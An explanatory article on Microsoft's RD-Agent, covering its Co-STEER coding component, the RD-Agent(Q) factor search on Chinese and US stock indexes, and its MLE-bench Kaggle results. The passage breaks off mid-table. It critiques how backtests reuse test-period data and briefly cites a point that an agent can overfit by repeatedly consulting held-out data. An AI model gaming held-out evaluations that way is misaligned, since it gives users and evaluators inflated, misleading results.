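# Microsoft's RD-Agent, an open-source framework for automating data science and quantitative finance research

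## Where RD-Agent came from and how its basic loop works, 2023 to 2024

RD-Agent is an open-source framework from Microsoft Research Asia that uses large language models to automate part of a data scientist's work. It proposes an idea, writes code to test it, runs the code, and uses the result to choose what to try next. One pass through these steps is a research-development loop, where research (the "R" in the name) means proposing ideas and development (the "D") means implementing them.

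A user installs RD-Agent on a Linux machine, supplies a key for a language model, and starts one of several ready-made scenarios with a single command. According to Microsoft's project page, the input can be a folder of financial reports, the URL of a research paper, or the name of a machine learning competition. The stock-market scenarios need only the default settings. The user receives working code, a score for each attempt, and a log of what the program tried.

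RD-Agent is an LLM agent, a program that lets a large language model act in steps, such as writing code, running it and reading the output. Users can change the language model it calls, known as the backend model, without changing the rest of the system, so any RD-Agent score applies only to a specific combination of framework and model.

RD-Agent was first used in quantitative investment, where researchers look for factors. A factor is a formula computed from market data that is meant to predict which stocks will do better. Researchers evaluate a factor by running a backtest, which simulates how a trading strategy would have done on past prices. RD-Agent runs its backtests on Qlib, Microsoft's open-source platform for quantitative investment research. Anyone who tries enough factors will find some that fit the past by luck, so researchers use validation data to choose between candidates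 and hold back separate test data to evaluate the final choice. The default settings in RD-Agent's *Finance Quant Agent* documentation use 2015 and 2016 for validation and January 2017 to August 2020 for testing.

The other main field is Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. An organiser publishes a dataset, entrants submit predictions for cases whose answers only the organiser has, and the highest-ranked entrants earn gold, silver or bronze medals. Past competitions are convenient tests for agents because an agent's results can be compared with those of the thousands of people who entered. MLE-bench, the benchmark on which RD-Agent later became known, consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions.

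### The 2023 proposal

RD-Agent began as a paper about a prototype called Arda. Yang, Yang and colleagues (October 2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Model for Automatic Evolving of Industrial Data-Centric R&D Cycle*, described industrial research as a search problem. An experiment *a* combines a way of handling the data, a model to train, and a way of evaluating it, so the space of possible experiments is A = D × M × E. Running the experiment yields a set of measurements, y = f(a). A user's wish has to become a target measurement plus constraints that shrink A. The agent then picks experiments, runs them, and adds each result to its stock of knowledge K:

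K(t+1) = K(t) ∪ {(a, y)}

The agent uses K to choose what to try next. It has to balance ideas that will probably score well against ideas whose outcome is uncertain and therefore informative. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for tuning numerical settings, is a special case of this scheme. The general case is harder because an action can be a piece of code, and each trial uses so many resources that the agent has few results to learn from.

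Yang and colleagues drew four research questions from this: how well language models can understand what a user in a specialised field wants, whether they can come up with ideas worth testing, whether they can operate professional tools to run the tests, and whether they can carry lessons from one task to another.

Arda had two main design ideas. First, plans had to be written in terms of Qlib's building blocks, which split a long plan into small coding tasks, each within one module. Second, Arda stored every past experiment, indexed by numerical representations (embeddings) of its data, model, evaluation method and goal, so that the agent could look up similar ones. If two stored experiments used similar models but ranked far apart, the difference between their datasets became a candidate for the next idea.

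The group tested Arda with GPT-4-32K on investment tasks, using 5 to 20 cases for each question. Domain experts gave most of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first round Arda averaged 0.967, against 0.802 for GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt and 0.831 for GPT-4 told to reason step by step. The largest gap was in turning plans into running projects (0.995 against 0.747 and 0.825). The scores reflect whether experts found the plans accurate, professional and feasible, and whether the code ran and matched the plan. They don't measure investment returns.

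The evidence that stored knowledge helps is even weaker. In the main results, after several rounds, the full system scores 0.85 for its ideas and a version without the R&D-specific knowledge store scores 0.82. The task-by-task scores in the appendix reverse this order, so one of the two must have its labels swapped. With five tasks, the difference is too small to show much either way. The reported gap is wider for applying lessons to new requirements, at 0.96 against 0.85.

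Yang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 wrote acceptable code for a self-contained module when the instructions were clear. It failed more often when the parts of the code depended on one another, as a model's initialisation, training and prediction code do.

### A benchmark for reading and implementing methods

If code was the weak point, the group needed to measure it without relying on expert opinion. *Towards Data-Centric Automatic R&D* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, April 2024) introduced RD2Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can read about a method and then implement it correctly. It contains 27 financial formulas from public reports and six neural network architectures from published papers. Annotators wrote a reference implementation for each.

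In the first stage of the test, the model extracts the methods from the raw documents. Its F1 score combines the share of methods it found with the share of its finds that were correct. In the second stage, it writes code from scratch, with 20 independent attempts at each task. For formulas, Chen and colleagues recorded how often the code ran, how often its output had the required format, and how closely the computed values correlated with the reference. For architectures, they compared the shape and values of each layer's output with the reference.

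The models did well at extraction, with LLaMa3-70b reaching the highest F1, 0.869, and the two GPT-4 versions scoring just above 0.8. Implementing the formulas was much harder. GPT-4-turbo, the strongest model tried on them, produced code that ran in 80% of attempts, but the output had the right format in only 38%. Its average correlation with the reference was 0.568, compared with 0.251 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the architectures, GPT-4-turbo reproduced the simplest one perfectly, but its code for the hardest, VisNet, ran in 45% of attempts and rarely gave the right values.

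The correlation figure somewhat overstates the model's performance. For one easy formula, only one attempt in 20 had the right format, and its correlation of 0.852 is listed as both the average and the maximum. The averages therefore seem to include only attempts with readable output, so a formula with one success can score as high as one that the model implements every time.

Some errors were elementary, such as using the trading volume column where a formula needed volatility. When Chen and colleagues added a fuller description of the data to the prompt, the accuracy of the values rose above 99%. Other errors came from missing trade knowledge. One formula required an operation called "IndNeutralize", which any practitioner would know as removing the effect of a stock's industry. GPT-4 defined a function with that name but left it empty except for a comment that the user should fill it in.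 These results describe the models of 2023 and 2024, not what current ones can do, but they explain the design of what the group built next.

### Co-STEER

Co-STEER is the part of RD-Agent that writes code. *Collaborative Evolving Strategy for Automatic Data-Centric Development* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, July 2024) starts from the observation that a programmer new to a field improves by making mistakes and remembering the fixes. Co-STEER imitates this with two cooperating agents, one that schedules tasks and one that implements them.

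1. The scheduling agent receives a list of tasks and draws a graph of dependencies. If solving task A would help with task B, and A is simpler, it draws an arrow from A to B and gives a reason. It then picks the tasks to attempt first. In one printed example it chose two simple ratios and a mid-price formula, and put off the factors that track how such ratios change over time.
2. The implementing agent writes code for a chosen task and runs it. It collects the error messages from Python and a written critique from the language model.
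3. When a task succeeds, the knowledge base stores the whole history: the task, each attempt, the feedback on it, and the final code.
4. When a new attempt fails, the agent searches the knowledge base for similar errors, where most earlier systems would search for similar tasks. It puts the failed code and the later successful version into the model's prompt.
5. The results go back to the scheduling agent. Repeated failure marks a task as hard, and the scheduler turns to easier ones or drops it.

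Searching by error helps because the code for two financially unrelated factors can fail on the same quirk of a Python library, and because a complicated new task often has no similar task in the knowledge base. Experts supply a small set of solutions at the start.

In the main experiment, with GPT-4-turbo as the backend model throughout, Co-STEER reached an average correlation of 0.646 with the reference implementations. The best alternative, GPT-4-turbo with a few examples in the prompt ("few-shot"), reached 0.454. Yang and colleagues give the improvement as 44.5%, though their own figures work out at 42%. They write of 27 test cases, but the appendix lists nine factors, and the mean of those nine is exactly the published result. Broken down by the kind of data behind each factor, the results look like this:

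| Kind of data | Right format, few-shot | Right format, Co-STEER | Average correlation, few-shot | Average correlation, Co-STEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company fundamentals | 0.300 | 0.933 | 0.587 | 0.446 |
| High-frequency trading | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.701 |
| Daily price and volume | 0.833 | 0.733 | 0.107 | 0.791 |
| Mean | 0.433 | 0.611 | 0.454 | 0.646 |

Nearly all of the gain in correlation comes from the price and volume factors. The apparent loss on fundamentals is probably an artefact of averaging only the readable outputs, since one of the few-shot scores there comes from a single success in ten attempts.

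A bigger problem with the baseline is that GPT-4-turbo, without any added technique, scored slightly higher than Co-STEER on the same nine formulas in the April benchmark, with an average correlation of 0.680. Prompts or model versions may have differed between the two papers, and the high-frequency scores are too sparse to be very informative. On price and volume factors alone, Co-STEER still leads, 0.791 to 0.607. But that lead is far smaller than the July paper suggests, and the safest interpretation is that Co-STEER made GPT-4's code run and produce output in the right format more often.

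A second experiment tested the scheduler by giving Co-STEER 40 candidate factors, 13 of them too vague to implement, and comparing the scheduler's picks with random ones. Average correlation was higher with the scheduler when there were five factors to implement (0.280 versus 0.211), ten (0.519 versus 0.417) or twenty (0.792 versus 0.532), but slightly lower with fifteen (0.584 versus 0.594). The overall improvement was about 24%, though the results have no error bars.

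### One factor through the loop

The appendix to the Co-STEER paper shows how the system works in practice by following a factor called Vol20. Vol20 is the standard deviation of a stock's daily returns over the past 20 trading days, neutralised for company size so that big and small firms are comparable. The hypothesis behind it is that a stock's recent volatility helps predict how it will perform next.

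GPT-4's first attempt loads the price data, groups it by stock, computes daily returns and their 20-day standard deviation, and divides by market value. The code crashes because grouping by stock adds an extra level to the table's index, so the result no longer fits back into the original table. The model then writes two critiques of the code. The first identifies the index mismatch. The second points out that dividing by market value does not neutralise for size, a mistake that no error message could have revealed.

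Co-STEER now searches its knowledge base for the same kind of error and finds it in the history of PctTurn20, a factor based on changes in turnover. A later version of that code worked. It also properly neutralises the factor by regressing it on market value and keeping the part that market value doesn't explain. Co-STEER adds both the crashed and working versions to the prompt for the next attempt at Vol20.

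The retrieved fix avoids the crash by no longer grouping the data by stock. The code instead compares each row with the one 20 rows earlier, which may belong to a different company. So a solution stored as a success can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing, and Co-STEER will then offer it as an example for other tasks. Expert solutions can catch this kind of mistake during the warm-up phase, but on new tasks the agent has only the Python output and the language model's own critique to check its work.

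The published case ends with that prompt, before any backtest. In the full loop, the finished factor would go to Qlib, which trains a prediction model with it and simulates trading. *R&D-Agent-Quant* (Li et al., 2025) describes this step in RD-Agent(Q), the later finance version. Co-STEER writes the code, a backtest runs it on market data, and a feedback stage passes the lessons to the next round. For Vol20, the next hypothesis might be to use a longer window, or to combine it with another factor if volatility alone added little.

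The 2023 paper gives a real example of how one round leads to another. A user asked for a portfolio of mainland Chinese shares with a small maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak), without reducing the return. Arda had already studied missing values, normalisation and data splitting. It identified outliers as a topic not yet studied, formed a hypothesis about clipping extreme values, and designed a group of experiments that held everything else constant. It then stored the conclusion with the plan and the code.

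### Release and first scenarios

Microsoft released RD-Agent on GitHub in August 2024. A notice for the front page of Qlib, *Update README.md to show rdagent in qlib front page*, gives the date as 8 August. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, dates the repository's creation to 3 April and lists the permissive MIT licence. RD-Agent was an internal project before the release, and Microsoft says the early commit history disappeared when the team removed confidential code.

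*Research & Development Agent*, the description of the first package, distinguishes two roles for RD-Agent. As a "copilot", it follows instructions to implement the model in a research paper or turn the formulas in financial reports into factors. As an "agent", it proposes its own ideas and refines them over many loops. The first version offered both roles in finance, the agent role for medical prediction models, and the copilot role for research papers in general.

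*RD-Agent* (2025), a Microsoft Research article published on 2 January, presented the same uses to a wider public, with Co-STEER as the development half and RD2Bench as the benchmark. It reported no new measurements. The article did not include Kaggle among its scenarios, but the current project page does, with RD-Agent tuning models and building input features for competitions.

RD2Bench measures whether code matches the paper it implements, which is enough to evaluate a copilot. An agent that proposes its own factors has no reference answer to match, so only a backtest or a held-back test set can show whether its ideas are good. By the end of 2024 the group had published quantitative results for implementation and expert opinions on ideas, but no investment results. The package has carried a disclaimer since its first version that it is "not ready-to-use for any financial investment or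 advice".

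## Searching for stock-market strategies, 2025

*R&D-Agent-Quant* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported RD-Agent's first investment results in May 2025 and introduced RD-Agent(Q), the version for quantitative finance. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Quantitative researchers usually search for factors separately from designing the model that turns those factors into predicted returns. RD-Agent(Q) does both, because a factor only helps if the model can use it.

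### The five units

RD-Agent(Q) divides the research-development loop among five units:

1. The specification unit assembles the background for the task: what the user wants, how the market data look, what format the output must have, and where the code will run.
2. The synthesis unit reads the earlier hypotheses and their results and proposes the next one. Its prompt asks for one to five factors at a time, beginning with simple ones, and for a new direction if several attempts fail.
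3. The implementation unit is Co-STEER, which writes the code. It gets up to ten attempts at each task.
4. The validation unit removes duplicates, adds the remaining factors to the best set so far, and runs a backtest on Qlib. If the loop produced a new model, the unit tests it with the best existing factors. This unit uses no language model.
5. The analysis unit compares the result with the best so far, suggests a next hypothesis, and chooses whether the next loop should work on factors or on the model.

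To find duplicates, the validation unit takes every pair of an existing factor *m* and a new factor *n*. It computes the correlation between their values across all stocks on each day *t* and averages it over the days. The new factor's score is its highest average with any existing factor:

score(n) = max over m of [ mean over t of corr(F(m,t), F(n,t)) ]

If the score is 0.99 or higher, the unit drops the factor. This removes little more than outright copies, since a factor that correlates at 0.95 with an existing one stays in. As printed, the formula would also keep an exact mirror image of an existing factor, which has a correlation of −1. *X-Alpha* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a competing system, sets a limit of 0.60 in either direction for its final portfolio.

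An example printed with the prompts shows what the analysis unit does. The hypothesis was that more elaborate momentum and volatility factors would raise returns and perhaps reduce losses. The annual return rose from 7.69% to 9.71%, but the maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, grew from 7.5% to 13.3%. The example answer describes this as a slight increase and replaces the old best result with the new one. Whether a result counts as an improvement therefore depends partly on the backend model's judgement.

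In one factor search, the program kept the results of 8 out of 36 trials. Li and colleagues sorted the 36 hypotheses into six groups by the similarity of their wording and found that the eight came from five of the groups. The program typically refined an idea for several rounds, moved to another, and sometimes returned to an earlier one.

### Measuring a strategy and choosing what to improve

The choice between factors and model depends on eight measurements of the current strategy. Four of them are also the main figures in the results:

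- The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation, across stocks on a given day, between predicted and actual returns, averaged over all days. Zero means no predictive power. Values are small in practice, and the highest in the paper's main experiment is 0.0532.
- The annualised return is the compound growth rate per year. With daily returns r(t) over T trading days, it is [(1 + r(1)) × … × (1 + r(T))]^(252/T) − 1, where 252 is the number of trading days in a year.
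- The information ratio is the average daily return above a benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that difference and multiplied by √252. Li and colleagues use the risk-free interest rate as the benchmark, which makes their figure a Sharpe ratio. It rewards steady returns but doesn't show whether a strategy beat the market.
- The maximum drawdown is the largest percentage fall from a peak to a later low. A portfolio that rises from 100 to 120 and then drops to 102 has a maximum drawdown of 15%.

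Three of the remaining measurements are variants of the IC. Rank IC uses only the order of the stocks, and the other two measure how stable the IC and Rank IC are from day to day. The eighth measurement, "SR", is presumably the Sharpe ratio. If so, it duplicates the information ratio, which the scheduler also receives.

RD-Agent(Q) treats the choice as a two-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, in which a player must learn which of two machines pays better while playing them. It uses linear Thompson sampling. For each option, the program estimates coefficients that predict the reward from the eight metrics, and tracks how uncertain those estimates are. In each round, it randomly draws a set of coefficients for each option from their plausible range, multiplies them by the current metrics, and picks the option with the higher total. The draws vary widely for an option with little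 data, so the program still tries it occasionally.

Here is one choice with invented numbers and only two metrics, rescaled to 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose the average coefficients are (0.5, 0.3) for improving factors and (0.2, 0.6) for improving the model. On average, the model looks like the better choice:

- factors: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38
- model: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44

But the program uses random draws, not averages. Say it draws (0.7, 0.4) for factors and (0.3, 0.5) for the model:

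- factors: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.52
- model: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.42

It therefore works on factors. If the reward is only 0.1, the program lowers its estimate for factors. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for each coefficient and a noise variance of 1, the average coefficients fall to about (0.48, 0.26), and the expected reward in the same situation falls from 0.38 to 0.35. The estimate for the model doesn't change, because the program didn't work on it.

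### Results on the CSI 300

The main experiment used the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in mainland China. The prediction models trained on data from 2008 to 2014, and the test ran from January 2017 to August 2020. The simulated trader held the 50 stocks with the highest predicted returns and paid 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales. Li and colleagues call the strategy long-short in the main text, but the procedure in their appendix includes no short selling. The search started with 20 factors from Alpha 158, a library of 158 technical indicators that comes with Qlib. It ran for 6 hours on factors or models alone, and for 12 hours on both.

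| System | IC | Annualised return | Information ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 158 library | 0.0341 | 5.70% | 0.85 | 7.71% |
| Alpha 360 library | 0.0420 | 4.38% | 0.67 | 7.21% |
| iTransformer model | 0.0270 | 9.79% | 1.23 | 11.51% |
| MASTER model | 0.0215 | 8.96% | 1.34 | 8.51% |
| RD-Agent, factors only, GPT-4o | 0.0489 | 14.61% | 1.68 | 7.50% |
| RD-Agent, factors only, o3-mini | 0.0497 | 11.84% | 1.36 | 9.10% |
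| RD-Agent, model only, GPT-4o | 0.0326 | 12.29% | 1.67 | 8.76% |
| RD-Agent, model only, o3-mini | 0.0469 | 10.09% | 1.70 | 6.94% |
| RD-Agent(Q), both, GPT-4o | 0.0497 | 11.44% | 1.32 | 8.11% |
| RD-Agent(Q), both, o3-mini | 0.0532 | 14.21% | 1.74 | 7.42% |

With o3-mini, the joint system's annual return was about two and a half times that of Alpha 158. It had the highest IC and information ratio but led on only three of the eight published metrics, and the ready-made Alpha 360 library beat it on Rank IC (0.0514 versus 0.0495). The factor-only search with GPT-4o had the highest return, in half the running time. With GPT-4o, searching for factors and models together gave a lower return than searching for either alone, so the evidence for joint search comes only from o3-mini.

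Li and colleagues paired each baseline factor library with LightGBM, a standard decision-tree method, and each alternative model with the same 20 simple factors. The baselines were therefore at a disadvantage, because none combined a large library with a specialised stock-prediction model, whereas RD-Agent(Q) could improve both. This disadvantage doesn't explain the factor-only results, which also used LightGBM. The results include no error bars and no figure for the index itself, so readers can't tell whether 14.21% was better than holding the CSI 300.

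According to Microsoft's project page, RD-Agent(Q) earns about twice the return of factor libraries with over 70% fewer factors, for under $10. These numbers come from different analyses. The only supporting factor count comes from a comparison of factor-only searches, where RD-Agent reached an IC similar to that of Alpha 158 and Alpha 360 with 22% of the factors. That comparison measured predictive power, not returns, and Li and colleagues don't report how many factors the joint system used to earn 14.21%.

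The $10 covers only the fees for calling GPT-4o or o3-mini during a run of up to 12 hours. It excludes the server, which had 112 processor threads and four RTX A6000 graphics cards, and any subscription for the company data. Still, $10 is a very low cost for language model use.

The test of the scheduler is hard to interpret. With o3-mini, the bandit version returned 14.21%, a version in which the language model chose what to improve returned 10.09%, and random choice returned 8.97%. But the bandit version completed 44 loops in its 12 hours and the other two completed 33 each, so it had more chances to find something good. Li and colleagues attribute the language model version's slower pace to its extra model calls, but random choice was just as slow without them.

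The GPT-4o runs are a fairer comparison, with 38 loops for the bandit, 36 for random choice and 32 for the language model. The bandit's lead was smaller in these runs (11.44% versus 9.14% and 9.40%), and its IC was lower than the language model's (0.0497 versus 0.0523). The bandit may well be better than chance, but these runs aren't enough to show by how much.

### What the backend models already knew

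A language model trained on text from after 2020 may have learned which strategies worked in China between 2017 and 2020. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, and OpenAI released o3-mini in 2025. Li and colleagues reply that the backend model is never given prices or the dates of the data split, only a description of the data's columns and format. The prompts they print don't name the market either. This makes it harder for the model to recall specific events, but it can still suggest kinds of factors that its training data described as successful, and those will then do well in the backtest.

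Their other, stronger reply was to add tests in the September 2025 version of the paper on the CSI 500, an index of mid-sized Chinese companies, and the US NASDAQ 100. Both tests covered January 2024 to June 2025. Using o4-mini, the joint system had an information ratio of 2.17 and an annualised return of 19.8% on the CSI 500, and a ratio of 1.77 and a return of 28.4% on the NASDAQ 100. The best baselines had information ratios of 0.69 and 0.59, respectively.

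The training data for o4-mini end in June 2024, so five of the 18 test months fall before its cutoff. GPT-4o's training data end three months before the test begins. With GPT-4o, the ratios were lower, at 1.42 and 1.33, but still well above every baseline, so memory of the test period can't account for the whole advantage.

### Which dates the search learned from

A more serious problem arises if the backtests that guide the search cover the test period, because the test data are then no longer held out.

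The paper doesn't give the dates of these backtests, but RD-Agent's documentation does. According to the *Finance Data Agent* guide, the program backtests new factors on a data split whose test period runs from January 2017 to August 2020, analyses the result, and uses it to refine the next hypothesis. The default settings for the model search, in the *Finance Model Agent* guide, have the same dates and label them "test / backtest segment". The default settings for the joint search also have these dates and this label, and the documentation lists no other backtest period for that search. The validation data from 2015 and 2016 seem to be used only to decide when to stop training the prediction model.

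By default, then, RD-Agent(Q) chooses its strategies using data from the same dates that the paper uses for its final scores. The published experiments may have used other settings, but the dates match exactly, Li and colleagues mention no separate period for feedback, and the project page links to this documentation for readers who want to reproduce the paper. The 14.21% is probably the return of a strategy selected for doing well between 2017 and 2020.

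Selection of this kind inflates results even when no single backtest contains an error. A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but over 3.6 years the measured ratio will typically be off by about 0.5 in either direction. The bandit run with o3-mini had 24 valid loops. By a rough calculation, the best of 24 independent strategies with no skill would show a ratio of about 1.0. Over an 18-month test, it would be about 1.6, which is more than GPT-4o achieved in either of the new markets and not far below o4-mini's 1.77 on the NASDAQ 100. The real effect is probably smaller, because successive trials share most of their factors and aren't independent. Testing on later dates addresses the objection about memory, but it doesn't reduce the selection effect if the loop again took its feedback from the test period.

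One NASDAQ result looks odd in this light. The joint system with o4-mini ranked the stocks less accurately than a baseline called GATs, with a Rank IC of 0.0083 against 0.0169, yet it returned 28.4% a year against 6.8%. This can happen without any selection, since the portfolio held only the top 20 stocks and the Rank IC covers all of them. A search that kept whatever happened to earn the most would also be expected to produce such a result.

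The remedy is to keep data from a later period out of the loop entirely. In *AlphaDiverse*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) confine feedback to an earlier period, freeze the final model, and then test it on later data. Liu and colleagues also keep test results out of selection and feedback. *AQuA* (2026), a paper on another trading research agent, adds that prompt instructions are not a reliable safeguard, because an agent can overfit by repeatedly consulting the same held-out data.

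Statistical methods can correct for the number of trials, but they can't replace a check for leakage. *Hard to Fool* (2026) cites work by Gençay, whose strategy-discovery system applies such a correction. No strategy found by a language model passed it. Gençay also planted a strategy that had access to future prices, and it passed two standard tests for overfitting despite an implausible Sharpe ratio of 35. Li and colleagues write that Co-STEER checks factors for leakage, but the section they cite for this describes only the removal of duplicates.

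### How RD-Agent did in other groups' tests

By 2026, RD-Agent had become a common baseline for new factor-mining systems. In *QuantaAlpha*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on the CSI 300 from January 2022 to December 2025 with five backend models. They fed about 150 factors from each agent into the same LightGBM model. RD-Agent's annualised return was 3.58% with GPT-5.2, 2.36% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 1.89% with Gemini 3 Pro. It lost money with Qwen3-235B (−0.62%) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (−1.42%).

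A 20-factor subset of Alpha 158, similar to the set from which RD-Agent(Q) starts its search, returned 4.63%. RD-Agent's factors had a higher IC than that subset (0.0286 with GPT-5.2, against 0.0051) but did not produce a higher return. QuantaAlpha returned only 4.68%. Han and colleagues also found that the baselines' predictive power fell sharply in 2023, when the Chinese market shifted from large companies towards small ones.

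RD-Agent(Q) did better in a comparison by Liu and colleagues, which used the same index and years but predicted returns over ten days and averaged the results of five runs. It returned 7.56% a year, second to the researchers' own X-Alpha at 13.79%. LightGBM on its own returned 6.83% but had a higher information ratio than RD-Agent(Q), 0.90 against 0.78. Both ratios varied by more than 0.2 from run to run, so RD-Agent(Q) and plain LightGBM performed about equally well.

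*AlphaLedger* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent comparison, testing strategies on the CSI 500 from January 2025 to July 2026. Its own system returned 31.6% a year. The next best strategy, GPT-5 writing factors directly, returned 22.0%, more than RD-Agent and the other agent frameworks in the test. A strong model may not need a research loop to write useful factors, although a difference in backend models could also explain the gap.

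All three groups were promoting their own systems and had little reason to optimize RD-Agent's performance. Some baselines are also adapted versions of RD-Agent. *From Feedback Loops to Policy Updates* (2026), for example, restricts it to a shared set of factor operations, and Han and colleagues tested only its factors, not its models. The market periods also differ from those in the original paper. Even so, neither CSI 300 comparison reproduces the large advantage over simple methods that Li, Yang and colleagues reported in 2025.

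All of these results, including the "real-market backtests" in the original paper's abstract, are simulations on historical prices. The paper, Microsoft's documentation and the later comparisons include no live-trading results for RD-Agent(Q). The closest RD-Agent(Q) came to an outside task was a Kaggle competition on predicting short-term price volatility. It got its best score there in its twelfth experiment, after it began to track how the gap between buying and selling prices changed over time, but Li and colleagues give no leaderboard rank.

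"R&D-Agent-Quant" acknowledges that the system relies on the language model's own knowledge of finance, doesn't read news or company filings, and works in batches too slow for high-frequency trading. The paper's disclaimer, like the package's original one, rules out use as financial advice. It also tells users to test the generated factors and models themselves.

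## Competing on Kaggle tasks, 2025

Kaggle competitions were a cleaner test of RD-Agent than the stock market because the agent could not see the test answers while it worked. In 2025 the Microsoft group published two rounds of results on OpenAI's MLE-bench and redesigned the agent between them.

### How MLE-bench works

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, started from 5,673 completed competitions, screened 586 of them by hand and kept 75. Kaggle often doesn't release the test answers even after a competition ends. In those cases the group split the public training data again, usually keeping 10% of it as a new test set. They sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting the time to train models:

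- Low: under 2 hours (22 competitions)
- Medium: 2 to 10 hours (38 competitions)
- High: more than 10 hours (15 competitions)

An agent receives the data, a task description, and a tool that checks whether a submission is valid but doesn't score it. The rules forbid looking up solutions online. They also forbid writing predictions from the language model's own knowledge, so the agent has to build a separate model to make the predictions.

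The grader compares the final score with the original leaderboard and awards the medal a human entrant would have received. Bronze requires a place in the top 10% in competitions with 1,000 or more teams, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999 teams, and the top 40% in those with fewer. The main result is the any-medal rate, the share of competitions in which the agent earns at least bronze.

By default, an agent has 24 hours per competition on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one A10 GPU. The best agent in the original paper was AIDE, an open-source program that searches a tree of candidate solutions. Using OpenAI's o1-preview, it earned medals in 16.9% of competitions.

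Hardware made little difference to AIDE when it used the weaker GPT-4o. It scored 9.1% without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. Extending the time limit to 100 hours raised its score to 11.8%. Repeated attempts helped more. AIDE with o1-preview reached 34.1% when Chan and colleagues counted the best of eight attempts.

Because the competitions are public, a backend model may have been trained on winning solutions. To test for this, Chan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise. GPT-4o scored 8.4% on the rewritten tasks and 8.5% on the originals, but they warned that this result might not hold for future models. They also pointed out that Kaggle tasks come with clean data and a fixed measure of success, whereas real research often involves working out what to measure.

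### Two agents and two traces

*R&D-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, May 2025) described the framework's first Kaggle results. This version of the framework divides the research-development loop between two agents. The researcher receives the scores of earlier solutions and proposes the next idea. The developer writes code for the idea and uses error messages to fix the code. It debugs on a small sample of the data and moves to the full dataset only when the code runs.

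The two agents can use different backend models. In some experiments, o3 did the research because the group considered it more creative, and GPT-4.1 did the development because it was good at following instructions.

RD-Agent can also work on several traces, or lines of successive attempts, and merge them. In the test of this feature, two traces each ran for up to 11 hours. The second received the history of the first, including its failures, so it could try something different. The agent spent the last two hours combining code and ideas from both. The paper describes traces as parallel, but these times add up to the 24-hour limit only if the two ran one after the other.

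With o1-preview, RD-Agent scored 22.4%, averaged over five runs, while AIDE scored 16.9% with the same model. RD-Agent ran on a machine with a third as many processors as AIDE's, half the memory and an older GPU, the V100. RD-Agent's lead came from the Low competitions (48.2% versus 34.3%) and the High ones (18.7% versus 10.0%). Both agents scored about 9% on the Medium competitions, which make up half the benchmark.

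The combination of o3 and GPT-4.1 scored 22.5% with one trace and 24.0% with two. The 1.5-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation across the single-trace runs (2.45 points), so it is weak evidence that merging traces helps.

### The six components of the October redesign

Yang, Yang and colleagues published a second version of *R&D-Agent* in October 2025, with a new design built from six replaceable components. The program records every attempt in a graph G, which links each solution to the earlier ones it built on. It repeats the following steps until the time limit T runs out:

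1. **Planning**, π = P(G, elapsed time, T). In roughly the first hour, the agent has a small computing budget and looks for new approaches. Later it can afford slower techniques, such as combining several models, and concentrates on refining what already works.
2. **Exploration path**, N = SelectParents(G, π). The program starts several branches with ideas that are as different as possible, because the first solution limits what later ones can become. Within each branch it builds on the best solution so far, and it merges the branches at the end.
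3. **Memory**, c = M(G, π). This component collects ideas and results from earlier attempts, including those in other branches.
4. **Reasoning pipeline**, i = R(c, N, π). The backend model identifies a few key problems with the current solution and proposes hypotheses for solving them. It rates each from 1 to 10 on its fit to the problem, expected impact, novelty, feasibility, and balance of risk and reward. Only one idea goes forward, since testing an idea costs far more than proposing it.
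5. **Coding workflow**, x = Dev(i, N). The code first runs on 10% of the training data and estimates how long a full run will take. The agent fixes any errors at this stage.
6. **Evaluation**, s = Eval(x). The program fixes the data split at the start so that scores from different attempts are comparable. Before submitting, it reruns the best solutions from each branch on the same held-out data and ranks them.

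After each pass, the program adds the parents, idea, code and score to G.

The memory component borrows its method from statistical physics. When a branch produces a new hypothesis *i*, the program gives every past hypothesis *j* a value U and draws some of them at random with probability p:

U(i,j) = α × S(i,j) × e^(−γL) + β × tanh(Δ(i,j))

p(i,j) = exp(U(i,j)) / Σₖ exp(U(i,k))

- S(i,j) measures how similar the two hypotheses are, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
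- L is the length of the path explored so far, and γ controls how quickly e^(−γL) shrinks. Similarity therefore counts for less as the search goes on.
- Δ(i,j) is the gap between the best score in the past hypothesis's branch and the best score in any branch. The tanh function keeps its effect between −1 and 1.
- α and β set the relative weight of similarity and score.

This example uses invented numbers, with α = β = 1 and γ = 0.1. Past idea A closely resembles the new hypothesis (S = 0.9) but comes from a weaker branch (Δ = −0.5). Past idea B is less similar (S = 0.3) but comes from the best branch (Δ = 0). Early on, at L = 2, A has a 51% chance of being drawn. At L = 20, its chance falls to 41%.

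No branch can beat the best of all branches, so by this definition Δ is never above zero and the score term can only lower an idea's odds. The size of the effect also depends on the scale of the competition's metric. A gap of 0.01 in accuracy hardly changes the odds, while a gap of 10 in a prediction error has nearly the maximum effect, and the paper mentions no rescaling.

The candidates are the sampled ideas, the branch's own hypotheses, and the best hypothesis found in any branch. The backend model can choose one, modify one, or write a new one.

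### Scores and costs

The main comparison in the October paper is with ML-Master, another open-source agent that searches a tree of solutions. Yang and colleagues took its official score and also reran it on their own hardware. These are the results from both versions of the paper:

| System | Backend model | Hours | GPU | Any-medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | A10 | 16.9% |
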